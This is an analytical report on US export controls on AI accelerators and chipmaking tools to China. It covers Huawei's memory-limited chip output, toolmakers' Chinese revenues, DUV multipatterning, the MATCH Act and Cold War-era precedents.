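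Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung shipped about 7 million of those stacks in the month after Washington announced HBM controls in December 2024, before enforcement began. Those 7 million stacks would equip about 875,000 accelerators before packaging losses, more than Huawei shipped in 2025.

Much of the Samsung memory was HBM2E, an older generation. Sales of this older memory helped Huawei because they supplied the part it was shortest of.

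Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites a report that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a much newer type, and plans a large expansion in 2027. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM because domestic makers can't produce enough.

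### From memory wafers to finished accelerators

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's accelerator output from its memory supply. CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. A full year at the higher rate would be 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI counts only about a quarter of that, or 90,000 wafers, towards 2026 output, because production rises gradually and an accelerator is finished five months after its memory wafer is started.

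In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, or 67,500 wafers' worth. XMC, a smaller Chinese company that makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, supplies Huawei with another 9,000 wafers' worth. Epoch AI expects these 76,500 wafers to provide memory for about 240,000 950DT accelerators. Each wafer supplies roughly three accelerators because each 950DT needs 32 good memory dies in four stacks, and many dies fail during production.

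Huawei has other sources of memory for the rest of its output.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, but parts of it are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. If CXMT and XMC delivered no usable HBM in 2026, an extreme reading of Downing's report, the total would fall to 1.26 million. Without the two timing adjustments, Chinese HBM would support about 960,000 accelerators and the total would rise to 2.2 million.

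Earlier forecasts were mostly too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's median estimate in December was 400,000, half of what IDC later counted for Huawei alone. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for 2025, very close to IDC's count. For 2026, however, they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million unless it obtained more foreign HBM, because Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000.

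Huawei got around part of that limit by designing the 950PR to use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories already made in large quantities. The chip is suited to the stage of inference that processes a user's request, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Slower memory restricts what customers can do with the chip, and Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, but customers still ordered more chips than Huawei could make.

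### The case that Huawei is limited by supply

McGuire argues that competition from Huawei doesn't justify loosening export controls, because Huawei can't make enough chips to compete with Nvidia. Even if Huawei made 2 million accelerators in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. By this account, selling older chips to China does Huawei little harm and helps Chinese AI developers a great deal.

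Epoch AI's later figures are similar. It measures output by the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed, and estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. An H200 counts as one H100 on this measure, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses in November had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for 2026.

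Orders and prices are consistent with a shortage. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in one data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Reuters reported that by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of the 950PR had risen by about 30% since January, and the price of the 910C by more than 20%.

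Rising prices are weaker evidence of a supply shortage than the full order books, because the cost of HBM has also risen sharply. Even a company short of customers might have to raise its prices if its parts cost several times more. Iluvatar CoreX, a small Chinese designer, gave ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use, which is also stronger evidence than the price rises.

McGuire's argument about Beijing's motives was weaker. In December 2025, McGuire said China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then approved exports of a much better chip, but Beijing kept most of those out too.

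Huawei's chips are also scarce partly because Nvidia's are missing from the Chinese market. In 2024, when customers could buy Nvidia's H20 freely, Huawei had to compete with the H20's discounted price. For 2026, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, which together would have more than twice the computing power of Huawei's expected output. If Nvidia had delivered them all, Huawei might have had to look for customers, especially among companies that train large models. Beijing planned to admit fewer than 200,000, which would hardly have affected Huawei's sales.

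### Smaller designers

Other Chinese chipmakers may lack customers even when Huawei cannot meet demand. Fortune (2025) reported that Cambricon's revenue rose about 4,300% in the first half of 2025, to 2.88 billion yuan (about $403 million). Nvidia sold no H20s to China in its second quarter that year, so some of Cambricon's new customers may have bought from it because they had no alternative. But this cannot explain all of the growth, because Nvidia had sold billions of dollars of H20s earlier in the same half-year and Cambricon's revenue started from only about 65 million yuan.

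By late 2026 small Chinese chip designers were also short of chips. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar had all raised prices, and Iluvatar was supplying ByteDance with 100,000 processors, about twice what it had shipped to all its customers in 2025. Imports would therefore have taken fewer sales from small designers in 2026 than in 2024. If the shortage eased, the designers whose software was least familiar to customers would probably lose sales first.

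Small designers and Huawei also compete for the same inputs. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others increase production. A small company that wins an order may just take memory that Huawei would have used, in which case extra demand for its chips would not raise China's total output until CXMT made more HBM.

### Software and its users

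Imports could slow Huawei's progress even in a year when it sold every chip, by drawing away demanding customers. Nvidia improves its products partly by seeing what problems such customers run into, and Huawei needs the same feedback to improve CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

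Huawei and DeepSeek then worked together to adapt DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's 950PR chip. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips, but it gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia. Epoch AI says such work could build on itself, as AI developers find faults in Huawei's CANN software, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more developers. It also notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

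This is the best argument that older chips can hold Huawei back during a shortage. Huawei would still sell its chips, but perhaps to customers with easier tasks, from whom it would learn less. The effect should be strongest in training, where the H200's advantage is large and CANN has done worst. In inference, Huawei already has the experienced users it needs. Its 950 series also supports the way CUDA programs divide up their work, which should make it easier for customers to switch.

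### Orders and new factories

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own capacity more effectively. Chinese chipmakers can finance factories more easily when a ban guarantees them a market, and they are planning several. SMIC aims to raise production at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding two dedicated factories.

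The Chinese state already provides much of that guarantee. Fortune (2026) describes a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technology such as chips. Chipmakers that can count on those orders have less reason to worry about imports of a few hundred thousand H200s. Patel and colleagues also note that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the American controls, and they expect imports to meet its AI companies' needs only while domestic production grows.

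Memory makers may be more sensitive to imports than SMIC is. Every H200 comes with HBM, so large imports would ease the shortage that now makes Chinese HBM so valuable. CXMT might then convert fewer production lines to HBM from ordinary memory, which also sells well. But HBM already sells in China for several times its price elsewhere, so CXMT has plenty of reason to expand. The main limit on its expansion is the time it takes to install equipment and reduce defects.

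Forecasts disagree about when the shortage will end. Forkast's *The Great Decoupling* (2026) reports a Bernstein projection that Chinese production capacity will exceed demand by 2028. The article may have misreported Bernstein's figures, since it gives Nvidia's 2024 share as 39%, while Tom's Hardware gives 66%. Epoch AI is much less optimistic about production. It expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, little more than in 2026, because Chinese memory will only just have replaced the foreign stockpile and the slower substitutes by then.

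If Bernstein is right, Huawei could have surplus chips in 2028. By then it should also have the Ascend 960, which it expects to outperform the H200. Under the present fixed threshold, the H200 would take few sales from Huawei before 2028, because Huawei has too few chips to sell. After that, the H200 would take fewer sales than its current popularity suggests, because Huawei would have a better chip, though some Chinese customers might still buy the H200 at a heavy discount. Under a sliding scale, Nvidia could by then be selling China a Blackwell chip, so Huawei would face a stronger competitor when it began to need more customers.

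## Older chipmaking tools and mature chips

Huawei is short of chips because Chinese factories cannot make enough processors and memory, and those factories still depend on foreign tools. Toolmakers make the same two claims as Nvidia, that Chinese revenue supports their research and that a ban would speed up their Chinese competitors. China could still buy most tools for less advanced chips after 2022, so these claims can be tested over a longer period than the ones about accelerators.

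### Selling a tool and selling a chip

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese chipmaker spends $1 billion on foreign tools for a production line that makes $500 million of chips a year for ten years. Chinese toolmakers lose up to $1 billion in orders, while Chinese chipmakers gain $5 billion in sales. An imported accelerator, by contrast, does not add to China's capacity to make accelerators, and newer models outperform it within a few years.

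A production line needs every type of tool, so a foreign sale can help or hurt Chinese toolmakers depending on whether they make the tool being sold. If no Chinese company makes a suitable lithography machine, a chipmaker that cannot import one does not build the line, and Chinese firms that would have supplied its furnaces lose those orders. Selling China the lithography machine therefore creates business for Chinese makers of other tools, while selling it a foreign furnace takes an order from a Chinese furnace maker.

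New toolmakers also need a factory that will try out their machines on a working line, where a fault can ruin many wafers. A chipmaker with access to a proven foreign tool has little reason to take that risk. This argument resembles the one about CUDA but is probably stronger, because testing a new machine costs a chipmaker more than testing a new chip costs a programmer.

Governments can enforce controls on tools more easily than controls on chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that the tools are heavy, made in small lots, and hard to transport, install and maintain. Maintenance also gives toolmakers influence after the sale, whereas Nvidia has no comparable influence over an accelerator it has delivered. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's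 *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

### How DUV machines print finer patterns

The wavelength of light limits how closely a lithography machine can print lines. The smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is

half-pitch = k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures the range of angles at which the lens can focus light on the wafer. The value of k depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and immersion lithography, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to 1.35. If k is 0.28, the half-pitch is about 40 nanometres, so the lines repeat every 80 nanometres. With the same k, an EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33 would reach a half-pitch of about 11 nanometres.

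The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40 nanometres, twice as densely as a DUV machine can print in one pass. Chipmakers can print every second line and then fill the gaps with another exposure. They can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two narrow lines in its place. Repeating this process doubles the density again. The second method replaces some of the lithography with deposition (adding thin films) and etching (removing material), and the tools for these steps are among those that Chinese companies make best.

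Every extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each pass spoils 1% of the chips. With one pass per layer, 90% of the chips survive these steps. With four passes per layer, 67% survive, and the factory needs four times as much machine time for those layers. A chipmaker that relies on extra passes can increase its output of advanced chips by buying more of the older machines, so limiting the number of machines sold matters as well as limiting their quality.

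SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's 2023 phone in this way. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* cites an assessment that SMIC succeeded because it could still get foreign equipment, including ASML's DUV machines and American tools. Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, said SMIC should be able to reach 5 nanometres with the same machines.

Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They probably print mostly mature chips. But a factory can switch an immersion machine from mature chips to advanced ones, so a machine sold for making car chips could also be used to make Huawei's processors.

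### What the toolmakers earned in China

Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, sells machines for most steps other than lithography. In November 2022 it expected the new controls to reduce its revenue by as much as $2.5 billion in its next fiscal year, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Its Chinese revenue in that fiscal year was $7.2 billion, almost exactly the same as the year before. The company may well have lost the sales it expected to lose, but Chinese customers bought enough permitted tools to make up for them.

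The table gives the company's accounts in billions of dollars, for fiscal years ending in late October. Its revenue from China includes sales to foreign-owned factories there.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China revenue | China share | R&D | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25.8 | 7.3 | 28% | 2.8 | 10.7% |
| 2023 | 26.5 | 7.2 | 27% | 3.1 | 11.7% |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 10.1 | 37% | 3.2 | 11.9% |
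| 2025 | 28.4 | 8.5 | 30% | 3.6 | 12.6% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 28% | 3.1 | 12.7% |

The company sold about $7.5 billion in China in fiscal 2021, based on the growth rate in OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*. After about four years of controls and a large expansion of Chinese chipmaking, its sales there are only slightly higher.

China was most valuable to Applied during the slump of 2023. In the quarter that ended in October 2023, Applied sold $3.0 billion of equipment and services there, up from $1.3 billion a year earlier, while its sales in Taiwan fell from $2.1 billion to $0.9 billion (Applied Materials, 2023). Total revenue stayed at $6.7 billion, and research spending rose 9%. Supporters of sales have cases like this in mind, where Chinese orders for older tools carry an American company through a bad year elsewhere. Even so, Applied returned $3.2 billion to its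 shareholders over that fiscal year, slightly more than it spent on research, so it had some room to keep its engineers without the Chinese orders.

Applied Materials has since increased its research spending whether its Chinese revenue fell or rose. In fiscal 2025, its Chinese revenue fell by $1.6 billion, but it raised research spending by $337 million. In the nine months to July 2026, its Chinese revenue rose 2% and its research spending rose 15%. Demand for AI chips explains much of this growth. The company's total revenue for fiscal 2026 rose 21% to a record $34.45 billion, as Kwon (2026) reported in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*.

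A complete loss of the Chinese market would still have hurt Applied more than it would hurt Nvidia. At its average gross margin of 48.7%, Applied's Chinese sales in fiscal 2025 brought in about $4.2 billion of gross profit, equal to about half of its $8.3 billion operating profit. Without those sales, it could have kept its whole research budget and still made about $4.1 billion in operating profit, but its managers would have had to choose between research and the $6.3 billion they spent on dividends and share buybacks. The loss from a ban on selected tools would be smaller.

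Lam Research, an American company that specialises in etching and deposition, depended on China even more. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, China provided about 43% of its revenue, or $2.28 billion, according to Zacks' *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?* The company expected that share to fall below 30% in 2026 and estimated that new limits on shipments would cost it $600 million, which is only about a tenth of its revenue in the March 2026 quarter. Lam Research (2026) then reported record revenue for the June quarter and credited AI demand.

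China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and the company expected about 20% for 2026. If Chinese sales had held steady, total sales would have had to grow by 65% for the share to fall that far, so Chinese sales probably fell.

### Stockpiling or lasting demand?

If the surge in Chinese tool purchases in 2023 and 2024 was mostly stockpiling, exporters should not count on that revenue continuing, and a ban would cost them less than their sales in those years suggest.

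Chinese chipmakers went on a "shopping spree" for Dutch and Japanese equipment in the long period before those countries' controls took full effect, according to CSIS. The surge in European and Japanese tool exports and the later fall in China's share of ASML's sales both fit that account.

Applied's sales in China followed a different pattern, a slump and then a boom that roughly made up for it. From February 2021 to July 2022, they averaged $2.0 billion a quarter, by OpenCapital's figures, which agree with the company's own annual totals. Over the next four quarters, they were about $2.4 billion below that rate in total, and over the following three, they were about $2.7 billion above it. Since then they have averaged about $2.2 billion a quarter, so no second slump followed the boom. Chinese customers seem to have delayed orders in the first year of the controls, while exporters sorted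 out what they could sell, and then caught up.

Some of the later purchases may still have been precautionary, since Chinese buyers had reason to fear new rules every year. In November 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), Applied expected Chinese spending on tools to fall in 2026 because of tighter controls, but its own Chinese sales had not fallen by July. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond. Applied's steady Chinese sales of about $2 billion a quarter look like lasting demand, although Chinese toolmakers are competing for more of it each year.

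### The rise of Chinese toolmakers

The Chinese state began a large programme in 2014 to develop the country's chip industry, including its toolmakers. Seven years later, most Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign tools. Chinese toolmakers had only about 10% to 15% of their home market before the export controls, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, which attributes the small share to low demand from customers.

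Chinese toolmakers' share of the market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the 30% target in *Made in China 2025*, Beijing's industrial plan. If the market had stayed the same size, this shift would have raised Chinese toolmakers' sales by 40% and cut foreign companies' sales by 13%. Applied's Chinese revenue fell by 16% in fiscal 2025, close to that 13%, though Lam's was still growing fast late in the year.

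Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching and thin-film deposition, where they supply 40% of the domestic market. Naura, the largest, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. AMEC, another Chinese toolmaker, specialises in etching. Beijing met its target for tools but missed its target for chips. It wanted Chinese factories to supply 70% of the chips the country used by the end of 2025, and they supplied about 30%.

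The government has also put direct pressure on buyers, reportedly telling companies to choose Chinese chips and tools even when the foreign ones are better. Chipmakers have been removing American equipment from their production plans, a practice called designing out. In an earlier CSIS study, many American toolmakers reported rising sales in China but said sales would have risen much faster without designing out. Applied's nearly flat sales in a growing market look like an example.

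CSIS concludes that the controls did more for Chinese toolmakers than decades of industrial policy had. The timing supports this, but by 2025 the toolmakers also had ten more years of subsidies and experience, and a boom in factory building had brought them many new customers. Some of their growth would have come without the controls. The controls also hurt the toolmakers by restricting the foreign components they needed for their own machines.

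### Restricted and unrestricted tools

If open sales slow substitution, Chinese firms should have made less progress in replacing the tools that foreign companies could still sell. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have different lists of restricted tools, but all three control advanced tools more strictly than older ones. Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of advanced equipment since July 2023, including some tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to TrendForce.

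| Type of tool | Foreign sales to China | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Never allowed | A reported prototype |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Licence needed for more advanced models; others largely open | No proven replacement in advanced factories |
| Etching and deposition | Advanced tools restricted; older ones largely open | About 40% of the domestic market; technology at or near the level needed for advanced chips |
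| Oxidation and diffusion furnaces for 28 nanometres | Largely open | Naura has about 60% at SMIC |

Immersion lithography seems at first to support the exporters' case. Chinese companies could buy many of ASML's machines, and no Chinese firm's machines have replaced them. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-run maker of lithography machines, announced in 2023 that it would deliver a machine capable of making 28-nanometre chips. Yet ChinaTalk describes lithography machines as the main equipment that Chinese factories could not replace if ASML's stopped working.

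Lithography is also the hardest of these tools to make, and a ban has not quickly led to a substitute either. Seven years after the Dutch government blocked China's first EUV purchase, China's best EUV machine is reportedly a laboratory machine in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers built with parts from older ASML equipment. A factory needs a machine that can run reliably day and night. Technical difficulty explains more of the differences in the table than export rules do.

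Open sales did not stop Chinese chipmakers from switching to domestic tools for mature chips. Furnaces are better evidence of this, because they are easier to make and foreign suppliers could keep selling them for 28-nanometre lines, yet SMIC bought most of its furnaces from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker. CSIS thinks Chinese toolmakers' wider gains in market share also come mainly from tools for mature chips, which export controls affected least.

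But the controls probably influenced those purchases too. A chipmaker that had seen Washington ban advanced etching machines had good reason to look for a Chinese furnace before furnaces were banned too. The unrestricted tools would be a poor comparison group in a difference-in-differences study, because buyers' fear of further bans affected both groups. If Chinese firms gained 25 percentage points in restricted tools and 20 in unrestricted ones, the estimated effect of the controls would be 5 points, even if they had caused most of both gains.

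Comparing the years before and after 2022 avoids that problem. Until then, chipmakers could buy most foreign tools and had little reason to expect a general ban, and Chinese toolmakers stayed at 10% to 15% of the market despite heavy state support. This is among the best evidence that open sales can slow the switch to Chinese tools. But buyers trusted the supply then, and many of the same tools remained on sale later without having the same effect.

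### Mature chips

Foreign companies have been mostly free to sell mature chips to China, except to companies on the Entity List. Chinese capacity to make them nevertheless grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and China now has about half of the world's capacity, according to CSIS. Total public funding for the country's chip industry since 2014 is estimated at $150 billion. CSIS describes one project, a factory in Wuxi for the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, that was to receive almost $2 billion from the national chip fund and a local investor.

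Most of this growth cannot be a response to a ban, since it began years before the controls and in products that foreign companies could sell. It is evidence against the idea that selling chips openly will by itself stop China from building factories. But even with the new factories, about 70% of the chips that China used in 2025 were foreign. Many customers therefore still preferred imports when they could get them.

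Since 2022, buyers of mature chips have been switching to Chinese suppliers more quickly, partly as a hedge against new controls. CSIS also mentions government pressure and says Chinese mature chips have become more competitive.

Foreign tools helped the expansion more than foreign chips slowed it. Tool shortages did cause delays early on. In February 2023 SMIC warned that trouble getting key equipment might delay mass production at a $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters, and analysts expected Japan's rules to hinder even 28-nanometre production. The later growth in capacity suggests that the delays were short. Chinese chipmakers found enough foreign tools, and more Chinese-made ones, to keep building.

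### The proposal to stop DUV sales and servicing

Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to make the Netherlands and Japan control chipmaking tools as strictly as the United States does. The original version would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools (which etch at very low temperatures) anywhere in China, for mature as well as advanced chips, according to the Office of Representative Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Legislators later narrowed the bill but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

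On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence bill that include a version of the MATCH Act. According to ChinaTechNews' *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* (2026), allied governments would have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' tools. Companies would need a licence to service equipment at Chinese chip factories. Factories in China with non-Chinese owners would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

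The bill's supporters want to ban what they call "chokepoint" equipment, which the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) defines as tools that adversaries cannot produce themselves. This definition fits the economics fairly well, because banning such a machine takes capacity away from Chinese chipmakers but gives Chinese toolmakers little business in the short run, since they have nothing comparable to sell. Foreign companies could keep selling other tools, such as furnaces, for which they compete with Chinese firms. The bill does not follow this logic for the factories of named companies such as SMIC, which would lose access to a much wider range of foreign tools and would have to buy Chinese ones.

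American companies are already barred from servicing tools at China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not, which supporters consider unfair. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China provides as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That cannot be true of ASML, which makes only about 20% of its total sales in China. IO+ reports that ASML's service revenue there is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

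Ending the service could damage Chinese chipmaking more than ending new sales, because it would affect machines already installed. Some experts think these machines would all stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, since most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and would stay in the country if ASML left. Parts are a bigger problem than staff. DUV machines need replacement lasers, which come mainly from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The bill leaves unclear whether these companies could keep supplying them. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might fill the gap, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many tools. Chinese chipmaking would probably continue, but with more downtime and defects on the lines that make Huawei's processors.

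ASML argues that the bill would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Another executive told the Dutch parliament in December that it could erode the company's technological lead and provoke Chinese retaliation. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that if sales continued, Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market.

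Both sides therefore expect China to develop its own machines but disagree about what would delay it. Chinese lithography firms have had state support and willing customers since the EUV ban, which weakens Dassen's argument because a DUV ban would add less to their motivation than the first controls did. A DUV ban could still help them by forcing SMIC to test an inferior Chinese machine that it would otherwise refuse. Chipmakers with no hope of legal servicing would also have less to lose by taking ASML's machines apart to copy them. Until those efforts succeeded, however, China would have fewer working machines.

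The argument about research funding is weak for the next two years. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimates that the bill puts €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk but thinks the company could sell most of those machines elsewhere. ASML has said it cannot meet demand in 2027 or 2028, so losing Chinese orders would cost it little in those years. If the AI boom ended before the five-year rules did, ASML could lose other orders, as Applied did in 2023, but without Chinese orders to replace them.

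The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It objects mainly to Washington's claim to regulate Dutch exports. Under decrees it issued in 2026, Beijing can severely punish a foreign company that abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. If the bill passed, ASML might have to choose between breaking American rules by servicing a machine in Shanghai and breaking Chinese rules by refusing.

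## Earlier periods of open and restricted sales

Before the MATCH Act, Washington had already tried to make its allies follow common export rules. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, Japan and most NATO countries belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris to agree on lists of technology that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. A related body covered China.

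### CoCom and Soviet technology

Historians give CoCom limited credit for keeping the Soviet Union behind. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates give different sizes for the lead in the 1970s, and both came from officials who favoured strict controls.

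The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology anyway. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were collecting it, and American and West German companies helped to build the country's most advanced chip factory. The article blames the country's continued lag mainly on central planning. Adopting a new process could make factory managers miss their production quotas. By the time engineers had copied a Western production line, Western companies had moved on to a better one.

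Legal imports did not help Soviet industry much either. Hanson found that the Soviet chemical industry bought Western equipment and then kept depending on it. Supporters of selling older technology hope the same will happen in China. But a Soviet manager had little to gain from developing a substitute, whereas a Chinese toolmaker that replaces a foreign machine wins customers.

Some approved sales strengthened the Soviet military. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. A 1976 report for the Defense Department argued that export controls should focus more on the knowledge needed to make products than on the products themselves. By that reasoning, selling China an older lithography machine is riskier than selling it an older accelerator.

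The history of CoCom, the group that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War, is almost no help in judging whether chip exporters need the revenue from China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10% of CoCom members' total trade, while China bought 24% of the world's chips in 2024.

### Keeping China two generations behind

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, lets each member decide for itself what to export. Afterward, American officials tried to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the best commercial factories. This was a sliding-scale policy in practice, although no regulation mentioned it. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the practice in a draft report, three departments replied that no such policy existed, but one of them,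 the Commerce Department, also wrote that it limited exports of certain equipment to technology two generations behind.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) compared the smallest chip features that factories in China and the United States could make. The last column shows the Chinese figure divided by the American one.

| Year | China (nanometres) | United States (nanometres) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
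| 1986 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 1994–95 | 3,000 | 350 | 8.6 |
| 1997 | 800 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 350 | 180 | 1.9 |
| 2001–02 | 180 | 130 | 1.4 |

The auditors concluded that China had gone from seven to ten years behind to two years or less. By the ratio in the table, China was further behind in the mid-1990s than in 1986, so it did all of its catching up in about seven years.

CoCom ended just before this rapid progress, but foreign companies were also building factories in China at the time. Of the country's eight newest large chip factories in 2002, five were joint ventures and three were entirely foreign-owned. Some of the progress in the table therefore came from companies such as Motorola and Japan's NEC, which brought their own engineers and designs. A Chinese company that buys an older machine today gets much less help of this kind.

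American officials hardly enforced the two-generation limit. Between fiscal 1997 and 2000, they refused only 0.4% of equipment licences by value. In five years, they had made no visits to check how Chinese factories were using American chipmaking tools. European, Japanese and American companies all sold China equipment that put it less than two generations behind, and no other Wassenaar member considered these purchases a threat. The episode shows how hard it is for one country to keep a buyer a set distance behind when others sell similar machines. Because the limit did not hold, this period offers no evidence of how China would have responded to an effective one.

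Exporters lost little under this practice. The auditors asked American toolmakers for examples of sales lost to foreign competitors and could verify two. In 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore sell a machine to a Chinese research institute, which bought a similar one from Aixtron of Germany. In 2001 SMIC, tired of waiting for a licence, switched its order from the American company ETEC to Sweden's Micronic. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to SMIC. Each lost sale was worth a few million dollars, which could hurt a small toolmaker but was too little to affect the industry's research budget.

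GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that China's best factory was still one generation behind, making 65-nanometre chips when American companies were making 45-nanometre chips. But 82% of Chinese capacity was four to seven generations old. Foreign companies supplied about 97% of the chipmaking equipment China bought in 2006, worth $1.6 billion, while Chinese suppliers sold only $56 million worth.

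Chinese chipmakers advanced with foreign tools while Chinese toolmakers stayed tiny. This is consistent with the idea that open sales of tools help Chinese chipmakers and discourage Chinese toolmakers. But in 2002 the auditors had also found Chinese equipment too poor for modern factories, so a ban might have left chipmakers without tools. Chinese toolmakers also kept trying despite open sales. Their sales had more than doubled since 2003, and SMIC was already testing equipment from one of them, AMEC.

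### China's chip plans before 2018

The Chinese government has planned its own chip industry since 1956, when it named semiconductors a key priority, according to VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019). By 1985 state-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan, but only one factory met its production targets. In the 1990s the state tried joint ventures. One with the American company Lucent took eight years to go from plan to production, and by then its chips were out of date. Another, with NEC, started on time because most of the engineers running the factory were Japanese, but Chinese engineers learned less as a result.

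Older technology was on sale throughout these years. China neither caught up with it nor stopped trying to build an industry of its own.

China's government became much more ambitious in June 2014, when it published a new national chip plan. Central and local governments had been spending an estimated 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on the industry during each five-year plan. The new national and local investment funds aimed to raise $150 billion, and by 2017 they had raised just over $100 billion. *Made in China 2025*, with its 70% target for Chinese-made chips, followed in 2015.

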